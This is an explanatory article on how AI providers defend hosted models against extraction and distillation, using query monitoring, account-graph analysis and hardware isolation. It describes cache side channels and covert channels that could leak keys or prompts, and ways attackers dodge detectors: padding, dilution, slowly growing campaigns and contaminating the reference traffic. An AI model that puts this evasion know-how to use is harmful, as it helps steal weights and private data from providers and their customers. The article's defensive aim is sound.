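# Monitoring AI Deployments for Abnormal Access and Restricting Which Workloads Share Hardware with Sensitive Models

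## Basic concepts: hosted models, shared hardware and side channels

A hosted AI model runs on servers that its provider controls. Customers send it queries over the internet and receive answers, but they never hold a copy. Ordinary access control, meaning passwords, keys and permissions, keeps strangers away from the model but does little about two other risks. A customer with a valid account can send many well-chosen queries and train an imitation on the answers. Someone who runs a program on the same hardware can infer what the model is doing from how busy the machine is, even without permission to read the model's data.

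Providers address the risk of imitation mainly by monitoring queries, accounts, outbound traffic and hardware measurements for abnormal patterns. To reduce the risk from neighbouring programs, they rely mainly on isolation, which limits the workloads that may share hardware with a sensitive model. A model is sensitive if the loss of its weights, its abilities or its users' data would cause significant harm. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.

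### The path of a request

Suppose a company has trained a language model and rents one server in another firm's data centre to run it. NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a suitable server. It has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.3 terabytes in all. GPUs are the most common kind of accelerator, the chip that does a model's arithmetic. The server also has two conventional processors and two terabytes of system memory. These form the host, which runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs.

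The company stores the weights elsewhere, in encrypted files. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives a reference design in which a separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to a server that can prove it is running the approved software. The server then decrypts the weights and loads them into GPU memory. If the model has 400 billion weights at one byte each, a copy takes up 400 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU. Two GPUs can hold a copy with 176 gigabytes left over for working data, so the eight GPUs can hold four copies. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, runs this layout as 17 processes: four receive requests, four schedule the work, eight drive one GPU each, and one balances the load among the copies.

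Suppose a clinic wants the model to summarise a patient's notes. It opens an account and receives a secret key. The clinic's software attaches the key to each request and sends it to the provider's API (application programming interface), the entry point through which outside programs use the model. There, the provider checks the key, charges the account and can log the request. In a large cluster, a scheduler then picks one running copy of the model and adds the request to that copy's queue (*Simple is Better*, 2026).

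The GPUs handle the request in two phases. During prefill, they process the whole prompt at once and produce the first token (a word or piece of a word). During decode, they produce the remaining tokens, one per step. To avoid repeating work, the serving software keeps intermediate results for every token in a key–value cache, normally in GPU memory. It can also keep these results after the response is complete, so that the GPUs can skip part of the computation for a later request with the same beginning.

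Serving one request at a time would waste most of a GPU's capacity, so the serving software combines requests from different customers into a batch and runs the whole batch through the model in a single pass. Requests join and leave between steps, and when memory is tight they compete for batch slots and cache space, as *ServeCast* (2026) describes. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), the slowest operation in a step determines how long the step takes, so one customer's long prompt delays everyone else's next token. Serving software limits this delay by cutting long prompts into chunks. When cache space runs out, it suspends some requests and must later recompute or reload their intermediate results. If the clinic's request were suspended, the clinic would notice a pause in the middle of an answer.

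A tenant is a customer or internal team whose workloads the provider must keep apart from those of others. Co-tenancy means that different tenants' workloads run on the same accelerator, server or serving system. In the example, the clinic and a law firm are co-tenants in a mild sense if their prompts land in the same batch, because they share a serving system but neither can run its own code on the machine. Co-tenancy is closer if the company needs only three copies of its model and the data centre's owner rents the two spare GPUs to a stranger, whose programs then share the host with the model. They could even share a GPU with it, since some GPUs can be partitioned. This access lets the stranger time individual memory reads, while the law firm can time only the answers it receives.

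### What an attacker could take, and from where

In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) distinguish attackers by privilege, among them outsiders, compromised co-tenants and malicious operators of the infrastructure. For a hosted model, the outsider who matters most is a paying customer. Attackers can also be insiders, employees of the provider who have legitimate access to some part of the system. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

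The machine's operator, here the data centre's owner, is best placed to read a hosted model's data. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but according to Forough and colleagues they are two to four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, far too slow for a large interactive model. The weights, prompts and answers must therefore exist in readable form somewhere in the server while the model runs. Unless special hardware prevents it, whoever controls the hypervisor, the software layer that divides a server into virtual machines, can read them.

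| Asset | Paying customer | Another tenant on the hardware | Insider at the provider | Operator of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | At most by inference from very many answers | Indirectly, for instance through a leaked decryption key | By copying files or misusing a key | By reading memory |
| Abilities | By training on the model's answers | No direct route | By querying in bulk through internal access | By running stolen weights or collecting answers |
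| Users' prompts | By timing a shared serving system | By timing shared hardware | By reading logs | By reading memory |
| Facts about the design | Partly, from answers and response times | Partly, from contention for hardware | From code, documents and conversation | From memory and the software on the host |

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of these costs and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations), which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can also use the model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring.

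Leaked prompts, by contrast, usually harm the customer. The clinic wants to hide its patients' notes from both the model's owner and the data centre, while the owner wants to hide the weights from both the clinic and the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a threat model in which each party treats the others as possible attackers. They also distinguish two commercial arrangements. In the first, used in the running example, the company rents bare infrastructure and operates the API itself. In the second, a cloud firm sells access to models through its own API, as Amazon does with Bedrock, so the cloud firm receives the queries and is best placed to monitor them.

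Facts about a model's design are the hardest asset to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report on weights, point out that this knowledge is held in code, documents and researchers' heads, and that some of it could be explained in a short conversation. Outsiders may also partly infer an architecture from a model's outputs and response times. Someone who steals a design idea still has to train a model to use it, but with the necessary computing power and engineers, they can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Query monitoring and hardware isolation guard only the technical routes to this knowledge and do not prevent an employee from disclosing it.

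### Extraction and distillation

In an extraction attack, an attacker queries a model to reproduce its abilities or to recover information about its internals, which RAND treats as two separate attacks. Each answer depends on the weights, so in principle an attacker could calculate the weights from enough answers. The experts RAND consulted rated this anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible, and the main practical obstacle is the number of weights. Copying the model's abilities avoids that obstacle, because the copy only has to behave like the original and can have quite different weights.

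Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is an extraction attack only when it is done without permission. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, an authorised distiller may have access to the original model's internal probabilities or activations, whereas an attacker often sees only its outputs. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect and how much computing power they have for training. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so developers treat unauthorised distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

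Attackers particularly want the reasoning that leads to an answer. They may ask the model to write out its steps on hard scientific problems, criticise a chain of reasoning they supply, or explain how it would grade someone else's work. Teachers and software testers make the same requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes three large campaigns to rival laboratories, includes a sample request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless. Anthropic inferred an attack from tens of thousands of variations, sent by coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability.

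### Side channels and covert channels

In a small block of flats with one lift and one household on each floor, you can guess whether the family on the top floor is home by timing how long the lift takes to reach you on the ground floor. If it takes five seconds, it was close by. If it takes forty, it was at the top, so the last person to use it probably went up there and the family is probably in. You can infer this without seeing anyone or entering their flat. One long wait proves little, since the lift may have stopped on the way, but a month of timed waits would give you a fair picture of the family's habits.

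A side channel is an unintended signal from which an observer infers what another workload is doing. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers a program's execution time and memory use as well as physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. On a shared server, the signal often comes through a cache, a small and fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker's program can use the cache to observe another workload without accessing that workload's memory. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then reads the data back while timing each read. A slow read suggests that the other workload has pushed that item out of the cache.

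GPUs are promising targets for such measurements. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, note that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, which lets an attacker exploit contention for shared resources in fine detail and at scale. GPUs also expose their performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as cache misses, more openly than CPUs do.

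A covert channel uses the same kind of signal on purpose, between two cooperating programs that have no permission to communicate. Two residents who may not speak to each other could agree that a lift left at the top at noon means yes and one left at the bottom means no. In NIST's *covert timing channel* entry, one party varies its use of a resource and the other observes the change in response time. In the server example, the sender might be malicious code that got into the model's own software and has no network connection, and the receiver might be a program on the rented spare GPUs.

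These channels are usually slow, and RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through them. A hypothetical channel of a thousand bytes per second would need almost 13 years to leak the 400-gigabyte model. The same channel would leak a 32-byte decryption key in about a thirtieth of a second, and an attacker who had also copied the encrypted files could then decrypt the weights. Prompts are small too, so a slow channel is a serious threat to keys and private text even where it doesn't directly threaten the weights.

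### Why providers need both measures

Even perfect hardware isolation would not prevent extraction through the API. If the eight-GPU server were in a locked room with no other tenant, a customer training an imitation could still send every query with a valid key. Query monitoring would not detect the stranger on the spare GPUs, because he has no account with the model's provider and sends no prompts. His program reads its own memory, which it is allowed to do, and records how long the reads take.

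The law firm that shares a batch with the clinic falls in between. If someone there wanted to spy on other customers, the provider would see their requests, but each might look ordinary, and the provider would not see that the sender was timing the responses. Monitoring may catch an unusual pattern in the timing of the requests, while separating customers inside the serving system removes the signal the spy is trying to measure. Insiders and operators can bypass both defences, so a provider also needs records of who opens the stored weights, limits on outbound traffic, and hardware that encrypts memory.

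### How to judge a detector

A single query seldom reveals an attacker, so detectors often judge a batch of queries together, called a traffic window. The queries may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates also apply to detectors that use hardware measurements.

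Attacks are rare, so the false positive rate often matters more than it seems to. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows a day, of which 20 belong to attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 18 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless windows. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. If $p$ is the share of windows that belong to attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is

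$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the same detector would raise only about ten false alarms a day, and nearly two in three alarms would be real. A provider can usually lower the false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the detector then misses more attacks. A true positive rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

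## Detecting extraction from the text of queries

Customers' prompts are the most direct evidence of an extraction attack, but a single prompt reveals very little. People who copy language models usually take their queries from ordinary material, such as Wikipedia sentences, reading-comprehension exercises or medical questions, which a student revising for an exam may also send.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that a single query reveals little about whether it is part of an extraction attack. They tested DATE, which learns from normal text and gives each new text an anomaly score. It ranked an extraction query as more suspicious than a harmless one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. On the newsgroup posts and news stories that its developers had used, the figure was between 69.7% and 95.9%. A second method, the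 Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for the usual spread in each direction. It ranked the extraction query as more suspicious 70.1% of the time.

Some detectors nevertheless score queries one by one. *SAME* (2023), a method for image classifiers, hides part of each submitted image, reconstructs the missing part and computes an anomaly score from the result. Such scores help only if attack queries look unusual, but Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *D-ADD* that some legitimate customers send more unusual images than attackers do.

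An attacker can make every query look normal but usually still needs a large number of answers, so most work on detection now judges many queries together. If questions about fractions make up a tenth of an afternoon's traffic, for example, usage has changed in a way that no single question would reveal, although the cause may be harmless, such as a homework deadline.

### PRADA and its transfer to text

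*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early detector of this kind and tested it on image classifiers. Suppose a customer sends photographs to a model that recognises traffic signs. PRADA compares each new photograph with the customer's earlier ones that the model put in the same class, and records the distance to the most similar one. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a set threshold.

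The method relies on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary customers' images to follow much the same pattern. Many attacks at the time made new images by altering a few real ones by a fixed amount, so a large share of their distances had almost the same value.

On a handwritten-digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On the traffic-sign model, it missed one attack at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack but also raised many false alarms on a harmless sequence in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the method could evade detection by adding at least three to ten times as many dummy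 queries. Using several accounts would also evade detection, since PRADA analyzes each customer's queries separately.

PRADA also does not clearly separate normal customers from an attacker who sends ordinary pictures from another dataset. When Mei and colleagues simulated such an attacker, PRADA's scores for the two differed only slightly. Their own detector compares the features of each account's recent queries, taken from a sliding window, with those of the classifier's training data, class by class. Suspicious accounts then receive random labels. The comparison needs a fixed list of classes, which a general chatbot does not have.

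Liu and colleagues tested how well the older detectors transfer to text. They first kept PRADA's original procedure and measured the distance between queries by their difference in meaning. The detector flagged 51.6% of harmless query streams and 49.0% of attacking ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. Text attackers often take fresh sentences from a large collection, which need not produce an unusual pattern of distances.

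SEAT, another detector from image classification, did little better. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT uses a specially trained encoder to find the patterns of similarity that distinguish extraction queries. On text, it flagged 14.3% of harmless accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones. Liu and colleagues also tried CAP, which normally alters a model's answers based on how wide a range a user's queries cover. Used only as a detector, CAP flagged 1.9% of harmless users and 21.4% of attackers.

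### Comparing windows with maximum mean discrepancy

Liu and colleagues replaced these tests with a simpler one that checks whether the queries in a traffic window could have come from the same source as past harmless queries. The provider needs a store of past queries that it trusts to be harmless, but no examples of attacks.

The detector first passes each query through a sentence encoder, a small neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings receive similar embeddings, so each query becomes a point in a space of meanings and a window becomes a cloud of points. The detector then measures how far this cloud differs from a cloud of past queries. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each cloud with the similarity between them:

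$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=S_{XX}+S_{YY}-2S_{XY}.$$

Here $X$ is a batch of past queries and $Y$ is the incoming window. $S_{XX}$ is the average similarity between two different past queries, $S_{YY}$ is the average similarity between two different queries in the window, and $S_{XY}$ is the average similarity between a past query and a query in the window. A function $k$, called a kernel, gives the similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$. A common form is

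$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues averaged four kernels with different bandwidths, so that the result would not depend too much on one choice.

To see the arithmetic, suppose the encoder gives each query a single number instead of hundreds, and let $\sigma=1$. Two past queries lie at 0 and 1, and the incoming window has two queries at 2 and 3. Within each pair, the similarity is 0.607. Across the pairs, the four similarities are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore

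$$0.607+0.607-2\times0.222\approx0.77.$$

If the window's queries were at 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the average similarity across the pairs would be 0.743 and the estimate would be about −0.27. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each query's similarity to itself. When both groups come from the same source, it averages zero over many samples.

To set the detector's threshold, Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew two batches of past harmless queries, computed the MMD between them and took the 95th percentile of 1,000 such scores. For each incoming window, the detector draws 20 reference batches of the same size, computes the MMD between the window and each batch, and averages the results. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold, but it does not identify which queries or accounts are responsible.

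A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce false alarms on about 5% of harmless windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from their procedure. They set the threshold using comparisons between single pairs of batches, some of which score highly only because one batch happens to be unusual. An incoming window's score is an average over 20 reference batches, so these chance effects largely cancel out.

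A rough calculation supports this inference. If the batches are independent, only about a quarter of the variance in a single comparison comes from the incoming window, and averaging over 20 reference batches divides the rest by 20. The standard deviation of harmless scores then falls by nearly half. This moves the threshold from less than two standard deviations above the mean to about three, where false alarms are much rarer. Liu and colleagues' measurements are also consistent with the inference, since the false positive rate fell from 5.3% with one reference batch to 0.3% with five.

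### Detection rates and false alarms

For the main test, Liu and colleagues built fourteen pairs of attack and harmless query sets from four published extraction methods. One pair matched questions designed to extract medical knowledge with medical questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Others matched Wikipedia-based attack queries with film reviews, news stories or reading-comprehension questions. Each window held 1,500 queries. In every pair, 80% of the harmless queries served as the reference and the other 20% as harmless test traffic.

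The comparison included adapted versions of six other methods, all using the same embeddings, windows and harmless calibration data. One of them, pseudo-class energy, sorts past queries into clusters and scores how well each new query fits them. The last four columns of the table give the share of windows each detector flagged when attack queries made up 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the window.

| Detector | False positive rate | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
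|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

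MMD has by far the lowest false positive rate and the best results in most columns. The Mahalanobis distance catches more of the most diluted attacks, but it flags one harmless window in seven. The detectors ran at different false positive rates, so the table does not show which is more sensitive at a given number of false alarms.

Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At a 10% share, MMD detected at least 99% of the windows for twelve of the fourteen pairs. For the other two, in which Wikipedia-based attack queries were mixed with reading-comprehension questions, it detected 60.7% and 51.3%. At a 5% share, it detected only 4% of the windows for each of these two pairs, but every window for an attack that put its questions in a fixed template.

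Dilution is so effective because the signal shrinks with the square of the attacker's share of the window. If that share is $\rho$, the expected squared MMD is about $\rho^2$ times its value for a window of pure attack traffic, so a share of 10% leaves about 1/100 of the full signal and a share of 5% leaves about 1/400. Random variation between harmless windows is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries they contain. If an attacker halves their share, the provider therefore needs windows about four times as large to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio.

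Larger windows greatly improved detection in tests on five of the pairs. With 100-query windows, MMD caught 1.2% of the windows with a 5% attack share and 4.8% of those with a 10% share. With 1,500-query windows, it caught 74.4% and 93.6%. However, larger windows delay detection, since a customer who sends 50 queries a day takes a month to fill a window of 1,500. A provider can fill windows faster by pooling customers, but this lowers the attacker's share of each window.

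Suppose a busy service receives 10,000 harmless windows a day, or 15 million queries. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector raises 30 false alarms. If ten more windows each contain 10% attack traffic, it flags about nine of them, so fewer than one in four of the day's 39 alarms is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, two or three analysts can handle them. The Mahalanobis distance would flag eight of the ten attack windows but also 1,420 harmless ones, enough work for about 90 analysts.

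The provider can lower the threshold to catch more diluted attacks. On the same five pairs, moving it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6%. It also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%, which would mean 160 false alarms a day in the example.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is based on about six alarms in 2,100 harmless windows. Many of these windows overlap because Liu and colleagues drew them repeatedly from the same held-out queries. They also ran all their tests offline on public datasets and did not cover long conversations or agents that call tools. An agent may send dozens of similar requests to complete one legitimate task, and it is unknown how such traffic would affect the detector.

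### Tests on real chat logs

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the MMD test on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each internet address as an account and examined one week at a time, each with a few hundred active accounts. To simulate an attack, Khilar replaced 50 of these accounts with attacking accounts that together sent about 1,640 extraction queries a week. None of the attacking accounts sent more queries than a typical user.

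The results were much worse. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless weeks flagged 11.6% of them. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems, 32% of those that used programming problems and only 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. At the same false positive rate, the busy service above would face 1,160 false alarms a day instead of 30.

The most likely reason is the choice of harmless traffic. Liu and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their harmless test windows differed from the reference only by chance. Real traffic changes from week to week. When Khilar set another detector's thresholds just once, using early weeks, they flagged 12% of later harmless weeks instead of 1%. Windows from the same week also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Khilar saw no false alarms for one detector in 960 harmless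 windows, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. If each week counts as one observation, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%, whereas treating the windows as independent would put it below about 0.3%.

Ordinary users also coordinate without meaning to. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. According to Khilar, a provider can detect a campaign only when it looks more unusual than every group of ordinary users active that week.

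Khilar's best detector therefore looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. It summarises each account $a$ as a vector $y_a$, which records how the topics of its queries differ from those of the previous four weeks. It then removes the average departure for the week and compares each pair of accounts:

$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}\quad\text{for } a\neq b,\qquad R_{aa}=0.$$

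$R_{ab}$ is close to 1 when two accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction. Dividing by the lengths keeps the size of the departures from affecting it. The detector picks out the accounts that align most strongly as a group, scores how concentrated their topics are, and compares this score with those of groups picked in past weeks. Setting the diagonal entries $R_{aa}$ to zero prevents one user with a narrow interest, such as chemistry, from dominating the result. Khilar calls the method hollowed selection, after this emptied diagonal.

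The method is designed to withstand padding, in which an attacker mixes ordinary messages into each account's queries. If an account sends 30 everyday chat messages along with 30 maths problems, its average departure towards maths is halved but its direction doesn't change, so fifty such accounts still depart in the same direction.

Khilar fixed every setting and then ran the detector once on 17 later weeks not used in its design. It caught every campaign based on maths problems and between 50% and 57% of the campaigns in which half the queries were padding. The false positive rate was 1.9%, about twice the intended 1%. Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the unpadded campaigns in earlier weeks, which is a serious problem for PRADA, D-ADD and other methods that watch one customer at a time. *FDINet* (2023), an earlier method for image classifiers, tried to identify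 colluding customers by comparing how their queries distort the classifier's internal features.

Even hollowed selection detects a coordinated change of topic but not the reason for it. Khilar simulated a harmless team testing the model on a standard set of school maths problems. The detector flagged the team every time when it used ten accounts and 34% of the time when it used three. Developers and researchers run such tests routinely, so a provider should expect them to trigger some of its alarms.

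A bigger obstacle to deployment is that an attacker may control only a tiny share of a large service's accounts. In the main tests, the attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. An attacker with 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would control 0.05% of them.

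Some proposals avoid the need to recognise attackers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) links the random choices that a model makes when different accounts send similar queries. Each customer still receives answers with the usual quality and variety, but an attacker with many accounts collects answers that partly repeat one another. In the simplest version, 100 accounts that each send the same number of queries provide no more distinct answers than one account. *Let Them Steal* (2026) instead proposes *knowledge honeypots*, which steer the attacker's exploration of the model's knowledge towards decoys during the attack.

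### Evasion and contaminated references

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack that selects Wikipedia-based text to copy a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one variant, the attacker penalised queries that would raise the MMD. In the other, the attacker preferred queries close to the region the detector accepts as harmless.

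At a 5% attack share, these changes reduced detection from 84% to 70% and 78%, respectively. At 10% and above, the detector still caught every window. Both changes also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing gives about 50% on this task, so the attacker reduced detection modestly but lost roughly a third of the copy's advantage over guessing. The test covered only one task and two fairly simple strategies, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could do better, for example by paraphrasing queries.

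How much evasion reduces an attacker's gains depends on what the attacker's model can already do. Khilar trained a small model that initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. After 3,000 undisguised maths queries, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points. When ordinary messages replaced half the queries, it rose by 7.6 points, and the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. These are small experiments, and a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400.

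A second model already had most of the skill and mainly needed to learn how to present its answers. It gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and improved no further with 900, so this attacker lost nothing by padding its queries. A rival developer with a capable model may sometimes be closer to this case, so a provider cannot assume that evading detection will reduce what an attacker gains.

For an attacker whose model does lack the skill, Khilar derives a limit on the number of extra useful queries they can hide. Suppose a share $p$ of normal queries already falls in the useful area, the attacker sends $n$ queries in all, and the provider tolerates a false alarm probability $\alpha$. Against an ideal detector that knows which accounts to watch, the limit, counted on top of the normal share, is roughly

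$$\sqrt{2np(1-p)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

In WildChat, $p$ was 1.48% for maths. With 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks and $\alpha=1\%$, the limit is about 51 extra maths queries out of nearly 20,000. Real detectors are not told which accounts to watch, so actual attackers can send more than this without being detected.

Another way to evade a detector is to corrupt its idea of normal traffic. Both MMD and hollowed selection learn from past queries, and these may include an attack that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the harmless reference and recalculated the threshold:

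| Attack queries in the reference | False positive rate | Detection at 5% attack | Detection at 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5% contamination, the detector treats a window with 5% attack traffic as normal and a clean window as abnormal. The false positive rate of 62.7% is close to the original detection rate of 59.7% because the gap between clean and contaminated traffic is the same in both directions. A provider would notice if most of its harmless traffic raised alarms. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because the false positive rate stays the same, but it halves detection of the most diluted attacks.

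An attacker can cause such contamination by starting slowly. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks the detectors learned from. Hollowed selection caught 98% of campaigns that started abruptly but only 32% of those that grew gradually. Keeping an old reference alongside the current one helps somewhat. For an earlier detector by Khilar, a frozen reference raised detection of gradual campaigns from 12% to 44%, but with a 5.2% false positive rate. Old references also become less accurate as legitimate use changes, so the provider has to balance protection from slow attacks against false alarms.

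Some campaigns may go undetected however well the provider protects its reference. Suppose a harmless group with exactly the attacker's query pattern appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. Khilar proves that a detector with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ can then catch the campaign in at most a share $\alpha/\pi$ of the weeks in which it runs. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks, the detection rate cannot exceed 10%. The detector cannot distinguish the two groups, so every increase in detection also increases false alarms on the harmless one.

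An attacker can resell access to the model and record its answers to customers' requests. Because real people write these requests, the text of these queries may be indistinguishable from normal traffic. The provider must then look for other evidence, such as payment details or network addresses that connect the accounts.

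## Finding coordinated accounts

Large extraction campaigns use thousands of accounts. This lets the attacker collect far more answers than any one account may request, and losing an account to a ban barely slows the work. But someone has to register, verify and pay for these accounts, which leaves traces that a provider can find even when every prompt looks ordinary.

### Where the accounts come from

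Some AI developers, including Anthropic, do not sell access to their models in China, so a grey market supplies it. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes this market, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian. Suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for text-message checks, and accept payment through Chinese payment systems. If a model provider asks for proof of identity, suppliers forge it or travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the check in person.

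Many customers reach the model through a transfer station, a proxy server that forwards each request through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. The provider sees the proxy's account and network address instead of the customer's. Customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. According to Uren, operators can afford this because they collect free sign-up credits, split one premium subscription among several people, and sometimes charge for a leading model while sending requests to a cheaper one. They also sell logs of their customers' requests and answers to companies that train models.

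The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. They may be breaking the provider's regional rules, but most are not trying to copy a model. A laboratory that buys the logs gets training data without opening an account, so the person who writes a prompt and the company that trains on the answer can be strangers.

Campaigns also access models through several routes at once. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and the cloud platforms that resell its models. It calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans.

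### Linking accounts in a graph

To find such a network, a provider looks for things that supposedly unrelated accounts have in common. The simplest are a payment card or a network address. Request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, may show that the same unusual program sent the traffic of many accounts. Repeated prompt templates and timing are also clues. Accounts that one program controls may start and stop together, or one may stop at its limit just as the next starts.

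The provider can treat each account as a point in a graph and draw a line between two accounts that share an attribute. Here is a small invented example:

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Address X | Data-analysis template |
| B | Card 1 | Address X | Data-analysis template |
| C | Card 2 | Address X | Data-analysis template |
| D | Card 2 | Address Y | Data-analysis template |
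| E | Card 3 | Address X | A student's essay questions |
| F | Card 4 | Address X | A translator's documents |

If the provider draws a line between any two accounts that share at least one attribute, all six accounts form a single group, because A, B, C, E and F use the same address and D has the same card as C. The student and the translator become suspects because they use a popular proxy. If the provider requires two shared attributes, E and F drop out. D stays in because it shares both a card and the template with C, although it shares only the template with A and B. A graph can therefore reveal accounts that a direct comparison with the first suspect would miss.

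Counting attributes is crude, since some coincidences are much more common than others. A more careful method weighs each one by how much likelier it is when the same party writes both accounts' queries:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\prod_i\frac{P(s_i\mid\text{same party})}{P(s_i\mid\text{different parties})}.$$

Here $s_i$ is a shared attribute. Suppose the odds that two random accounts are related, meaning the same party is behind both, are 1 to 100,000. If related accounts share an address half the time and unrelated accounts do so one time in 1,000, a shared address multiplies the odds by 500, to 1 to 200. If a shared template is 8,000 times more likely for related accounts than for unrelated ones, it raises the odds to only about 1 to 12 on its own. Together, the shared address and template raise the odds to 40 to 1.

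The multiplication is valid only if unrelated accounts share the two attributes independently, and resellers break that assumption. A transfer station's software may add the same opening instructions to every customer's request. Its customers then share both an address and a template, and once the provider knows about the address, the template adds almost no evidence, so the odds stay near 1 to 200 instead of rising to 40 to 1. A shared card can mislead in the same way, because the reseller may have paid for both accounts. In that case the provider has found a reseller, which may justify closing the accounts but doesn't show that anyone was distilling.

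Busy proxies also add too many lines to the graph. If 10,000 accounts use one address, linking every pair takes about 50 million lines. A provider can give less weight to attributes that many accounts share, but this could hide large attack networks, whose accounts also share attributes on this scale.

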